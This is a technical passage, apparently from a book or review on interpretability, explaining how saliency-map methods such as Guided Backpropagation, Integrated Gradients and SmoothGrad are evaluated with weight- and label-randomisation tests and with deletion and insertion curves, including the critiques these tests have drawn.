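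Randomisation starts with the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. Randomising this layer alone makes the predictions arbitrary, so a map that is supposed to explain a class score should change at this first step.

### Measuring whether two maps are alike

Two of the study's four measures of similarity are versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels by score. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. One version keeps the signs of the scores, and the other uses only their sizes.

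The result can depend on whether the correlation uses the scores' signs. Suppose four pixels have scores of 4, −3, 2 and −1 on the trained network, and −4, 3, −2 and 1 on the randomised one. The unsigned correlation is 1, since the sizes haven't changed, but the signed correlation is −1. If a coin toss decided the sign of each score on the randomised network, the signed correlation would average 0 and the unsigned one would still be 1.

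The structural similarity index (SSIM) moves a small window over both maps and compares the average brightness, contrast and pattern inside it. The fourth measure uses histograms of gradients, where "gradient" means the change in brightness across the map, not the slope of the network's output. It divides each map into cells, counts how often the brightness changes in each direction within a cell, and correlates the counts for the two maps.

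To learn what a high value means, Adebayo and colleagues compared real maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. Every similarity measure averaged within 0.005 of zero. A high value therefore indicates a real resemblance, but two maps that trace the outline of the same bird will resemble each other far more than they resemble noise, even if one comes from a network that has learned nothing.

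### Which maps changed

Randomising the weights changed both gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that both methods passed. However, the similarity measures gave conflicting results for Grad-CAM. On Inception v3, its SSIM with the original map stayed among the highest of all the methods, probably because Grad-CAM maps are smooth and often blank over large areas, so most of the windows SSIM compares look alike wherever the bright region is.

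Before the fuller study, the same group had reached the opposite conclusion about the gradient in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). They measured only rank correlation, on 200 images per dataset, and found that gradient and Integrated Gradients maps stayed remarkably consistent while the middle blocks of Inception v3 were being randomised. They concluded that random networks produce explanations similar to those of trained ones. The fuller study compared maps both with and without signs.

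Guided Backpropagation failed the weight randomisation test. Adebayo and colleagues reported that its maps did not change on any network or dataset, no matter how many layers they randomised. They reported the same for Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map pixel by pixel.

Part of that result came from a programming error. A reviewer had noticed a sign of a problem before publication, according to the reviews of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the machine-learning conference NIPS published in 2018. In one example, Grad-CAM gave a corner of the picture a score of zero, but the corner was still lit in the Guided Grad-CAM map, even though multiplying by zero should have made it dark. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later confirmed a bug in the study's code that kept both kinds of map identical when the early layers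 were randomised.

The main finding still holds after the correction. When Sixt and colleagues randomised the last layer of VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, the Guided Backpropagation map stayed the same. They argue that a method that ignores the last layer cannot faithfully explain the prediction. But the bug casts doubt on one of the original study's most striking pictures, which shows Guided Backpropagation maps of a child's X-ray from two networks, one trained to estimate age from bones and one with completely random weights. The maps are virtually indistinguishable, but if the same code produced them, some of the similarity may come from the bug.

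Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps of a test photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised. The unsigned rank correlation, SSIM and the histograms also showed that the maps still resembled the originals, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. So the weights did affect which pixels counted for or against the class, but a reader would not have noticed this from a map that shows only the size of each score.

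Drawing a map can also hide the total of its scores. For Integrated Gradients, completeness ties that total to the network's output, so it usually changes with the weights. *A Note about*, a 2018 reply by Sundararajan and Taly to the workshop paper, prints the total under each map of an MNIST digit as more layers are randomised. Adebayo and colleagues rescaled every map to the same range, which discards the total. They argued that a person looking at the map cannot see the total anyway.

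Later uses of the test show how much its result depends on the measure. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and compared the maps before and after. Deconvolution, like the related method Guided Backpropagation, blocks negative signals during the backward pass.

| Method | Signed rank correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.102 | 0.584 |
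| Gradient times input | 0.082 | 0.621 |
| Deconvolution | 0.999 | 0.481 |

Randomising the weights hardly changed how Deconvolution ranked the pixels, even though, judged by SSIM alone, it appeared the most sensitive of these methods.

Cosine similarity, another common measure, can mislead in the opposite direction. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a medical image classifier with a built-in saliency map. After full randomisation, the map's rank correlation with the original was negative, and the top tenth of its patches overlapped with the original top tenth by only 0.109, about what chance would give. Yet the cosine similarity was 0.963, which on its own would look like a clear failure of the randomisation test. When all the scores are positive and vary smoothly, two maps have a cosine similarity near 1 even if they rank the regions differently. RISE maps also had a cosine similarity close to 1,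 which is unsurprising because RISE gives a positive score even to inputs the network ignores.

### Training on shuffled labels

The label test uses a network that has learned the wrong labels, rather than one with random weights, which has learned nothing. The experimenters shuffle the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and train a new network on them. Large networks can memorise such data, and Adebayo and colleagues trained theirs until the networks gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. On new images these networks did no better than guessing, because there was no pattern to learn.

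The experimenters then computed maps for the same images with this network and with one trained on the true labels. If the maps match, the method is insensitive to the relationship between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of medical scans, where an explanation that stays the same when diagnoses are assigned at random does not explain how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

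Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on the small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps broke up into disconnected regions. Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly too, but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, many scores changed sign, but the shape of the digit remained clear. They thought an analyst could easily mistake these maps for legitimate explanations, although the network had only memorised noise.

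This test is harder to interpret than the parameter test. Both networks have learned to tell the training images apart, and a NIPS reviewer pointed out that the features useful for memorising an image may also be useful for classifying it. If so, the two networks' maps could be somewhat similar and still be accurate.

### How multiplying by the input preserves the picture

Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the input, and Integrated Gradients multiplies an averaged gradient by the input's difference from a baseline. Only the gradients depend on the weights. In an MNIST image the background is exactly 0, so with a baseline of 0, both methods give the background a score of 0 whatever the gradient. The digit's outline therefore appears in the map of any network.

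Adebayo and colleagues tested this masking effect without a network. They multiplied ImageNet photographs separately by two sets of random numbers and compared the products. The input dominated the products, which stayed similar even when the random numbers changed drastically.

A simplified image shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a fraction p of the pixels is white, with value 1, and the rest are black, with value 0. Multiply the image by two unrelated random gradients, and let the tied black pixels share their average rank. With many pixels, the correlations between the two products are

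unsigned rank correlation = (1 − p) / (1 − p + p²/3)

signed rank correlation = 0

If a fifth of the pixels are white, the unsigned correlation is 0.8 / 0.813, or about 0.98. The maps look almost identical when the signs are dropped, even though the two gradients are unrelated. The experimenters found the same pattern when they randomised real networks. The effect should be weaker for photographs, which contain fewer exact zeros.

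A linear model shows the same thing without any approximation. Let f(x) = w · x, where w is the list of weights. The gradient is w at every point, so random weights give a map of pure noise, as they should. The average gradient on the way from the baseline x′ to the input x is then also w, so Integrated Gradients gives

IG(x) = (x − x′) × ∫₀¹ w dα = (x − x′) × w

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. With a black baseline this is the image times the weights, so random weights give a noisy copy of the image.

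The published paper has (x − x′) × w/2 here because it integrates wα instead of the gradient, w. The resulting halved scores violate completeness. With w = (2, −1), x = (3, 4) and a baseline of zero, the output is 2. The correct scores, 6 and −4, add up to 2, but the halved scores add up to 1. The mistake does not affect the argument, since halving every score changes neither the order of the pixels nor the look of the map.

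### Edges without learning

Guided Backpropagation does not multiply by the input, so its pictures need another explanation. The one Adebayo and colleagues offer starts from the structure of convolutional networks. They analyse a network with a single filter w of three by three weights. The network applies the filter at every position of a grey image x, passes each result through a ReLU and adds everything up:

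l(x) = Σ ReLU( (w ∗ x)(i, j) ), summed over all positions (i, j)

Here w ∗ x is the filtered image. Each ReLU is either on or off. Write a(i, j) = 1 if the ReLU at position (i, j) is on and 0 if it is off. Away from the border, a pixel affects only the nine filter results around it, and it affects each one through a single weight. Its gradient is therefore

∂l/∂x(i, j) = Σ a(i + k, j + l) · w(k, l), with k and l each running over −1, 0 and 1

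For a given filter, the gradient in this formula depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are on; the pixel's brightness doesn't appear. There are 2⁹, or 512, possible on-off patterns, so the gradient can take at most 512 values across all images. In an evenly lit region the pattern is the same at every pixel, so the gradient is constant and the map is flat. Near an edge the pattern can change, and the gradient changes with it.

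A single row of pixels illustrates this. Let the brightness be 1 on the left and 5 on the right, and let the filter weights be (1, −3, 1). Away from the edge, the filter gives 1 − 3 + 1 = −1 in the dark region and 5 − 15 + 5 = −5 in the bright region. At the edge, it gives 1 − 3 + 5 = 3 at the last dark pixel and 1 − 15 + 5 = −9 at the first bright pixel. Only the ReLU at the last dark pixel is on, so the gradient is 1, −3 and 1 at the three pixels centred there, and 0 everywhere else.

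With the filter (−2, 3, −2) instead, only the ReLU at the first bright pixel is on, and the gradient is −2, 3 and −2 across the three pixels centred on it. The map still marks the edge, even though the weights are completely different.

Random weights usually have mixed signs, so a random filter will often respond to a strong edge. A filter with weights of (1, 1, 1) doesn't, because all the ReLUs are on and the gradient is 3 everywhere. Adebayo and colleagues tentatively suggest that something similar happens in networks with many layers. A NIPS reviewer objected that such a simple network is partly an edge detector, in which case a map full of edges describes it correctly.

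Adebayo and colleagues also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no training data or classifier. For photographs given to Inception v3, the edge detector's output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. By SSIM, the maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants were the most similar to it, and these were also the methods that failed the randomisation tests. Edges often coincide with the object that the network names, so an edge detector's output can look like an explanation of the label.

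A network's structure extracts useful information even when its weights are random. The workshop paper cites an experiment in which features from a convolutional network with random weights were enough to classify MNIST digits with an error of 2%. A map that depends only on this structure might still be informative about the structure, but it cannot show what training added.

### Why Guided Backpropagation ignores the later layers

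Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that, for a network with random weights, one convolutional layer and enough filters, the Guided Backpropagation map is approximately the input image, whichever class the map is supposed to explain.

The proof depends on which filters are active. A filter's ReLU is on for an image patch only if the filter and the patch, treated as vectors, have a positive dot product. Each active filter therefore has a component in the patch's direction. The backward pass adds up the active filters, each multiplied by its weight in the output layer. Guided Backpropagation keeps only the positive weights, so the components in the patch's direction add up while the others cancel out, leaving the patch. The ordinary gradient also includes the negative weights, which are equally common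 in a random network, so the patch cancels out too, leaving only noise.

Nie and colleagues found that in a convolutional network with 256 random filters, the Guided Backpropagation map of a photograph of a tabby cat was recognisable, while the gradient map was noise. In a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, both maps were noise. A convolutional network needs far fewer filters to reconstruct the picture than a fully connected network needs hidden units, because each filter covers only a small patch.

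Training changes these maps, mainly through the early layers. Nie and colleagues found that the convolutional layers of a trained VGG-16 filtered out much of the background. Randomising only the first of these layers made the map blurry. Randomising the final, fully connected layers made almost no difference, even though those layers determine the predicted class. These results agree with the corrected version of the original test.

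Sixt and colleagues found the same insensitivity to later layers in several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, and explained it for the rules that pass back only positive relevance. Each step of such a rule multiplies the relevance scores by a table of numbers with no negatives, and repeating this makes different starting scores converge towards the same proportions. For example, if each step turns scores (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b), then starting from (1, 0), with all the relevance on the first unit, three steps give (2, 1), (5, 4) and (14, 13). Starting from (0, 1), they give (1, 2), (4, 5) and (13, 14). After three layers the results are almost proportional, even though the relevance started on different units.

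These rules start from the final layer's choice between "cat" and "dog", but in a deep network that choice has little effect on the relevance that reaches the pixels. On VGG-16, one of these rules produced nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" from the same photograph. The simplest LRP rule, which is equivalent to gradient times input in many networks, avoids this problem because it keeps negative relevance. Of the methods that modify the backward pass, only DeepLIFT passed the test. Like the simplest LRP rule, it lets positive and negative contributions affect each other during the backward pass.

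## What does passing or failing a randomisation test show?

Critics of the randomisation tests mostly accept that an explanation of a network should change when the network's weights do. They disagree about how to measure the change and how large it should be. This matters because researchers have used the tests both to reject attribution methods and to support them. For instance, *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) applied the parameter test to its own saliency maps to check that they work, and counted falling similarity as a pass.

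### Scores with and without their signs

Many heat maps show the size of an Integrated Gradients score but not its sign. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) report in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that Sundararajan and Taly found that Integrated Gradients passes the layer-by-layer test if the comparison keeps the signs. The signed correlations in the original study had also fallen to zero, so the two sides agree on the results but disagree about whether the test should compare signed scores or only their sizes.

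Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, computed Integrated Gradients on an Inception network with and without the final multiplication by the input's difference from the baseline. Without the multiplication, the maps looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original was about half as high as with it. But the rank correlation fell to nearly zero for both versions as soon as the last layer had random weights.

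Adebayo and colleagues reply that a person looks at the picture and not at the signed numbers. This is true when someone shows a clinician an unsigned heat map, but not when someone passes the signed scores to another program. The test's result therefore applies to the scores together with how they are displayed and compared, and drawing positive and negative scores in different colours may be enough to change it.

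Adding a step to the method can also change the test result. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) keeps gradient times input and LRP, but uses the gradients of all the class logits instead of only the chosen one, and sets some features' scores to zero as irrelevant. Both methods then pass. This doesn't establish that the new maps are more faithful, and the paper says only that the change possibly improves them.

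Two heat maps can also look alike when the calculations behind them differ. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes attribution as a set of weighted paths running backwards from the output to the input. A distance between two such sets can distinguish a trained network from a randomised one even when their heat maps are similar. Most users see only the heat maps, so they may miss this difference.

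### The task the network learned

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the attribution map for a random network may highlight the digit in an MNIST image because the image contains nothing else, while the map for a trained network may highlight it because it determines the label. A match between the two maps would then not count against the attribution method. Yona and Greenfeld suspect the same of ImageNet photographs, which often contain one centred object.

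They draw a causal diagram in which the task influences both the network and the images used to test it. Writing S(x; M) for the map of image x from network M, they average the effect of training over tasks t:

effect(x) = Σₜ [ S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′) ] · P(t | x)

Here Mₜ is a network trained on task t and M′ is a random one. Yona and Greenfeld call the task a confounder, meaning a common cause that creates a misleading association. The term seems too strong, because the original test already compares maps of the same image, so the choice of images can't create such an association. But the formula shows that the effect of training on a map depends on what the network had to learn.

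They then designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than a random one. In the simplest, they deleted half of the digit in about half of the MNIST images and trained a network to tell altered images from whole ones. For whole digits, its Guided Backpropagation maps clearly differed from a random network's. In another task, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each image. They trained one network to identify the digit and a second to identify what, if anything, had been added, and both reached 99% accuracy. For the same image, both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the object that each network needed for its task.

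The photographic version joins two small ImageNet pictures into one. The first comes from a group of five classes that includes espresso, and the second from a group that includes baboon. The correct label is always the first picture's class. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy after further training on these pairs. In the published example, its maps marked only the espresso, while the maps of a random ResNet-18 and of one with only ordinary ImageNet training marked both pictures.

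So Guided Backpropagation is not independent of training. But the evidence is example pictures without similarity scores. It also fits the earlier finding that this method responds to the early layers, since Yona and Greenfeld built their tasks to make the early layers of trained and random networks differ. A harder test would use a single network with two final layers, one naming the digit and the other the added shape. Both answers would then depend on the same early layers, so a method that ignores the final layer should give nearly the same map for each.

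Averaging over tasks also makes the test easier to pass. If training affects a map on one task but not on another, the average effect is still not zero. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a carefully run test may therefore be too weak a condition to separate the existing methods.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that the kind of data matters too. They trained BERT, a language model, to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. BERT turns each word or word fragment into a long list of numbers. The researchers added up the Integrated Gradients scores over that list to get one score per word. After randomisation, the median cosine similarity with the original scores was close to zero, whether or not the scores were multiplied by the input. The list has no visible outline for the multiplication to preserve, and positive and negative scores cancel in the sum.

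They concluded that saliency maps are more sensitive to the weights for text than for images. However, they based that comparison on cosine similarity for text and SSIM for images. They also reported rank correlations, which fell to nearly zero for both, so at least part of the difference comes from using different measures.

### Noise that looks like sensitivity

It is possible to pass the parameter test without looking at the network at all, by painting random numbers over the image and drawing new ones each time. Binder and colleagues explain why with the formula for SSIM. For one window of two maps,

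SSIM = (2mm′ + C₁) / (m² + m′² + C₁) × (2c + C₂) / (v + v′ + C₂)

where m and m′ are the mean scores in the window, v and v′ are their variances, c is the covariance between the maps, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Identical maps make both fractions 1. The first fraction compares the means and can never exceed 1. If the maps are unrelated, c is 0 and the second fraction shrinks to C₂ / (v + v′ + C₂). With variances of 0.05 and the usual C₂ of 0.0009 for scores between 0 and 1, that is about 0.009, so SSIM is close to zero whatever the means are.

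Binder and colleagues prove that the expected absolute SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero, as long as the expected covariance is not negative. Pure noise therefore gets a near-ideal result. Rank correlation has the same weakness.

Real attribution methods are not pure noise, but gradients in deep ReLU networks behave somewhat like it. Suppose a map consists of a pattern that randomisation leaves untouched, plus noise that changes with the weights and has three times the pattern's variance. The correlation between the maps before and after randomisation is then

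1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25

The method appears highly sensitive to the weights, although everything informative in the map stayed the same.

This objection casts doubt on passes and on any ranking by similarity, but not on failures. Independent noise lowers similarity, so it can help a method pass, but it cannot explain why a map doesn't change.

Running a method twice on the same trained network would catch one that outputs fresh random numbers, because the two maps would differ. It would not catch a program that seeds its random number generator with the network's weights. That program returns the same map every time for the same network and an unrelated map after any change to the weights, so it passes both this check and the randomisation test even though its maps are worthless.

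### What a faithful map should keep

Binder and colleagues also question whether a faithful map should change completely. The usual test starts at the output, so the lower layers keep their learned weights until the last steps. Write the network as

f(x) = g(φ(x))

where φ is the lower layers and g is the upper layers, which the experimenters randomise. If φ does not respond to a pixel, f cannot respond to it either, whatever g does. A faithful score for that pixel is close to zero both before and after randomisation.

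This alone can produce a very high similarity. Suppose φ ignores four fifths of the pixels, and the remaining scores have unrelated sizes before and after randomisation. The unsigned rank correlation is about 0.98, the same as for the black-and-white image multiplied by two unrelated gradients, because most pixels again have a score of zero in both maps. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether the zeros correctly describe what the network ignores, as they do here, or come from the picture and hide what the network did, as in that image.

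Binder and colleagues looked for this in photographs by randomising only the layers above the twelfth in a trained VGG-16, using five random seeds. In the LRP maps, skin, grass and the surface of a lake had low scores before and after randomisation, while the outline of a fish and the flagstick on a golf course stayed prominent.

Strong signals also tend to survive, because random weights can reverse a signal's effect but rarely let weak signals outweigh strong ones. Suppose a unit receives two groups with the same number of inputs, and every value in one group is at least ten times every value in the other. A theorem in the same paper shows that when the strong group raises the unit's output, the weak group has at most about a 3% chance of raising it by at least as much. The proof covers only a single unit, but the maps from whole networks look as it predicts.

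Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal around a layer and add it back afterwards. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, its 1,000 class logits remained clearly correlated with the originals, and the LRP map barely changed. The part of the map that passed through the randomised layer changed a lot, but the larger part passed through the skip connection. A faithful map should stay mostly the same when the network's output does.

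Their practical evidence is that randomisation tests and occlusion tests rank the methods differently. Occlusion tests cover the highest-scoring regions and measure how far the prediction falls. In these tests, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, although Guided Backpropagation had done worse than all three under randomisation. Zimmermann and Loho report a similar result for VGG-16 in a newer benchmark. In a test that removes the top-scoring 20% of pixels, Guided Backpropagation scored 2.30 and Integrated Gradients 1.85 (higher is better). However, they had selected the best layer for Guided Backpropagation, an advantage that Integrated Gradients did not have.

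Blurring the edges and textures of a centred object probably makes most classifiers perform worse, so a map that mainly traces the picture could do well under occlusion without describing any particular network. The conflict therefore does not show that the randomisation test gave the wrong result for Guided Backpropagation. Inheritance from the lower layers explains why part of a map persists, but it does not explain the method's worst failures. In those, the whole map stays the same after experimenters replace the final layer of VGG-16, even though the network has no skip connections and the replacement changes every class score.

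Binder and colleagues conclude that similarity can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but not which of two passing methods is better.

### Two repaired tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two new versions of the model parameter randomisation test, or MPRT. Smooth MPRT works like this:

1. Make 50 copies of the image and add different random noise to each.
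2. Compute the trained network's map for every copy and average the maps.
3. Randomise the layer nearest the input and average the new maps of the copies.
4. Compare the two averages, then randomise the next layer up and compare again, until no learned weights remain.

Averaging is meant to reduce the noise. In the example above, where the noise had three times the pattern's variance, averaging 50 maps with independent noise raises the correlation from 0.25 to 1 / (1 + 3/50), or 0.94. Starting the randomisation at the layer nearest the input deals with inheritance, because it destroys the low-level learned features first.

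On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, averaging raised the similarity most for gradient-based methods such as SmoothGrad and hardly affected Guided Backpropagation. The largest SSIM gap between two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise had made the gradient-based methods look better on the test, but removing it closed only about a tenth of the gap. Hedström and colleagues concede that noisiness is arguably a property of the method, so removing it may misrepresent the maps people will actually use.

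Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores in the trained network's map into bins and computes their entropy,

ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. Entropy is low when most scores fall into a few bins, and highest when they are spread evenly. The test then randomises the whole network, computes the entropy ξ′ of the new map, and returns the relative rise:

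(ξ′ − ξ) / ξ

Hedström and colleagues expect entropy to rise after randomisation because a random network's output is less certain, so its map should contain less information. Suppose four bins hold 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of the scores before randomisation and 1/4 each afterwards. The entropy rises from 1.75 to 2 bits, and the result is the relative increase, 0.25 / 1.75, or about 0.14.

This version needs only two maps per image, and the randomised network has no learned features left to influence its map. But a histogram does not record where the scores are in the image. If randomisation moves the highlight from the ball to an empty corner without changing the distribution of scores, the result is 0, the same as if the map had not changed.

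Hedström and colleagues applied Efficient MPRT to ten attribution methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and no method was best on all four. The test ranked Guided Backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original finding. They also included random maps, which ranked lower than under the original test but not always last. In some settings, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP scored slightly below the random maps, which is hard to accept if the ranking measures faithfulness.

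They also rated each version of the test for reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, based on whether its results stayed stable under slight disturbances and changed under severe ones. One of the new versions came first in all 16 comparisons, but its lead was often smaller than the variation between runs. The highest rating was 0.74, compared with 0.69 for the original test's highest. These ratings measure consistency, so a highly rated test could still consistently produce the wrong ranking.

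The maps from every method that Hedström and colleagues tried changed to some degree, so all the methods pass the yes-or-no test, including Guided Backpropagation. It passes because they randomised the whole network, and it fails when only the final layer is randomised. Randomising from the input tests whether a map depends on the learned features, while randomising from the output tests whether it depends on how the network turns those features into a decision.

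### How researchers use the tests now

*FedXCrop* (2026) uses the parameter test to qualify its results. The paper trains networks to recognise crop diseases from photographs of leaves, and identifies diseased tissue roughly, by its colour. For one network, the highest-scoring pixel in the SmoothGrad map fell on diseased tissue in about 62% of images, compared with about 16% by chance. That looks like good evidence that the network responds to the disease.

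The experimenters then randomised the network from the output downwards. With a random final layer, the SmoothGrad maps still had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the originals. The correlation was 0.81 after the next block was randomised, and fell to 0.32 only after four more. The Grad-CAM correlation started at 0.39 and ended at 0.18. The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails, and that much of its map reflects the structure of the image, regardless of what the classifier learned. By contrast, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says that SmoothGrad passes the original test, although it describes a randomised map that looks like the output of a noisy edge detector.

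Most of the objections apply to the *FedXCrop* result. The maps discard the signs, the averaging in SmoothGrad removes noise that would otherwise lower the similarity, and all 40 test images show apple leaves. The lower layers still had their learned weights when the correlation was high, so the similarity may partly reflect what they had learned. The paper's conclusion about image structure is therefore too strong.

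Randomising the final layer leaves the SmoothGrad map largely intact, so highlights on diseased tissue are weak evidence about how that layer produces a diagnosis. Counting how often the randomised network's maps also highlight diseased tissue would test this directly.

*qZACH-ViT*, the medical image classifier with a built-in saliency map, shows how much a ranking of methods depends on the measure. It compares 28 maps for each of six methods. The two rollout methods trace how the network's attention layers pass information between image patches. Two unrelated maps would share about 10% of their top tenth.

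| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

The paper treats lower similarity as stronger sensitivity to the learned weights. It calls Integrated Gradients the most clearly sensitive method on all four of its measures, but its figures do not support this. Integrated Gradients changed most by cosine similarity and by the fourth measure, a statistical divergence, but it kept more of its top tenth than any method except Attention Rollout. RISE kept the least, though it hardly changed by cosine similarity. Treating lower similarity as stronger sensitivity also stops making sense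 below zero, since a rank correlation of −1 would mean the same order of patches in reverse.

### Ruling out a method for a purpose

In the original study, Adebayo and colleagues called a method that fails the test inadequate for debugging a model, finding outliers in the data, and explaining the relationship between inputs and outputs that a model learned. The objections do not undermine using the test to judge a method for a particular purpose, provided that the experimenters randomise the part of the network that matters for that purpose and compare the maps in the form that people will use.

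Suppose an engineer wants a map to explain why the Breakout agent chose "left" over "right". The relevant test is to randomise the final layer, check that the logits have changed substantially, and compare the maps from before and after, displayed as the engineer will see them. If they are nearly identical, the method is unsuitable for explaining that choice. Noise cannot explain such a close match, and features inherited from the lower layers would explain only a partial resemblance. The method might still be useful for studying what the early layers respond to.

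If the maps do change, the engineer learns only that they depend on the final layer in some way. A program that outputs random numbers seeded with the weights would also pass this test, by a wider margin than most real methods.

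## Do high scores mark the inputs the network depends on?

Removal tests keep the trained network and erase the pixels with the highest scores to see how far the output falls, whereas randomisation tests change the network and leave the image alone. If a map of the Breakout frame correctly marks the ball as important, erasing the ball should change the logit for "left" more than erasing a patch of the same size elsewhere. Anyone who can run the network can do this without understanding how it works, which helps explain why removal became a common way to evaluate attribution methods. Other researchers plant a cue in the training data and check whether it receives high scores.

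### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two removal tests alongside RISE. The deletion test erases pixels in batches, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and records the probability the network gives its original answer after each batch. The deletion curve plots that probability against the fraction of pixels erased. The test result is the area under the curve, and a small area is good because it means the probability dropped early. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

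Suppose a picture has four patches, a map ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9. As the patches disappear in that order, the probability falls to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Joining the points with straight lines gives

deletion area = 0.25 × (0.9/2 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1/2) = 0.275

Restoring the patches to a blank picture might give probabilities of 0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, which is an insertion area of 0.7. If both tests use the same blank, deleting patches in one order produces the same pictures as inserting them in the reverse order. A map with the reverse ranking would therefore score 0.7 for deletion and 0.275 for insertion.

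For a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet, Petsiuk and colleagues reported a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727 with RISE, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 with Grad-CAM. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) measures faithfulness as the insertion area minus the deletion area, which would be 0.425 for the four-patch example.

These tests use only the order of the scores. Scores of (4, 3, 2, 1) and (100, 3, 2, 1) get identical results, although the second set gives the first patch far more importance relative to the others. Redundant inputs are a problem for these tests, as they are for occlusion. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, point out that when two active inputs are joined by OR, whichever is removed first looks useless. The full curve does fall once the second input is removed, but it can't show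 that the two were equally important.

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes both tests as measuring sensitivity along one particular sequence of altered pictures. Whether we can learn anything about the original picture from that sequence depends on how the network handles pictures with holes in them.

### How much of the drop comes from the holes

A photograph with half its pixels painted grey is unlike the images the network was trained on, and the output may change for that reason alone. The shape of the altered region can also affect the output. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region restored onto a plain canvas, which a classifier may call a balloon. They therefore start the insertion test from a blurred picture, which has no sharp edges. For the deletion test they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often guess the contents of a small blurred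 region from its surroundings.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels were enough to classify most of the pictures. The original network's accuracy therefore fell mostly because it had not been trained on such pictures, and only a small part of the drop came from lost information.

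A steep deletion curve is weak evidence by itself, since erasing inputs at random also produces one. Comparing the map with a random order only partly solves this, because some maps scatter the erasures, and many small holes may disturb the network more than one large hole.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) measured how unusual the pictures become during each test by their distance to the nearest ordinary example in the network's internal features. Deletion starts from an intact photograph, and 80% of the area under its curve came from pictures that were not yet unusual. For insertion, which starts from an empty picture, 80% came from pictures far outside the distribution. These results partly support deletion, since Hooker and colleagues' most dramatic figure comes from pictures with only a tenth of their pixels left.

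### The choice of fill

Deletion has a different weakness, because its results depend on what replaces the erased pixels. Picard and colleagues applied it to more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and the ranking of the methods changed with the fill. The fills included constant colours, noise, local averages and shuffled pixels. Insertion gave more stable rankings, but Picard and colleagues think this is because it gives high scores to any map that quickly makes the picture look normal again, whatever the fill.

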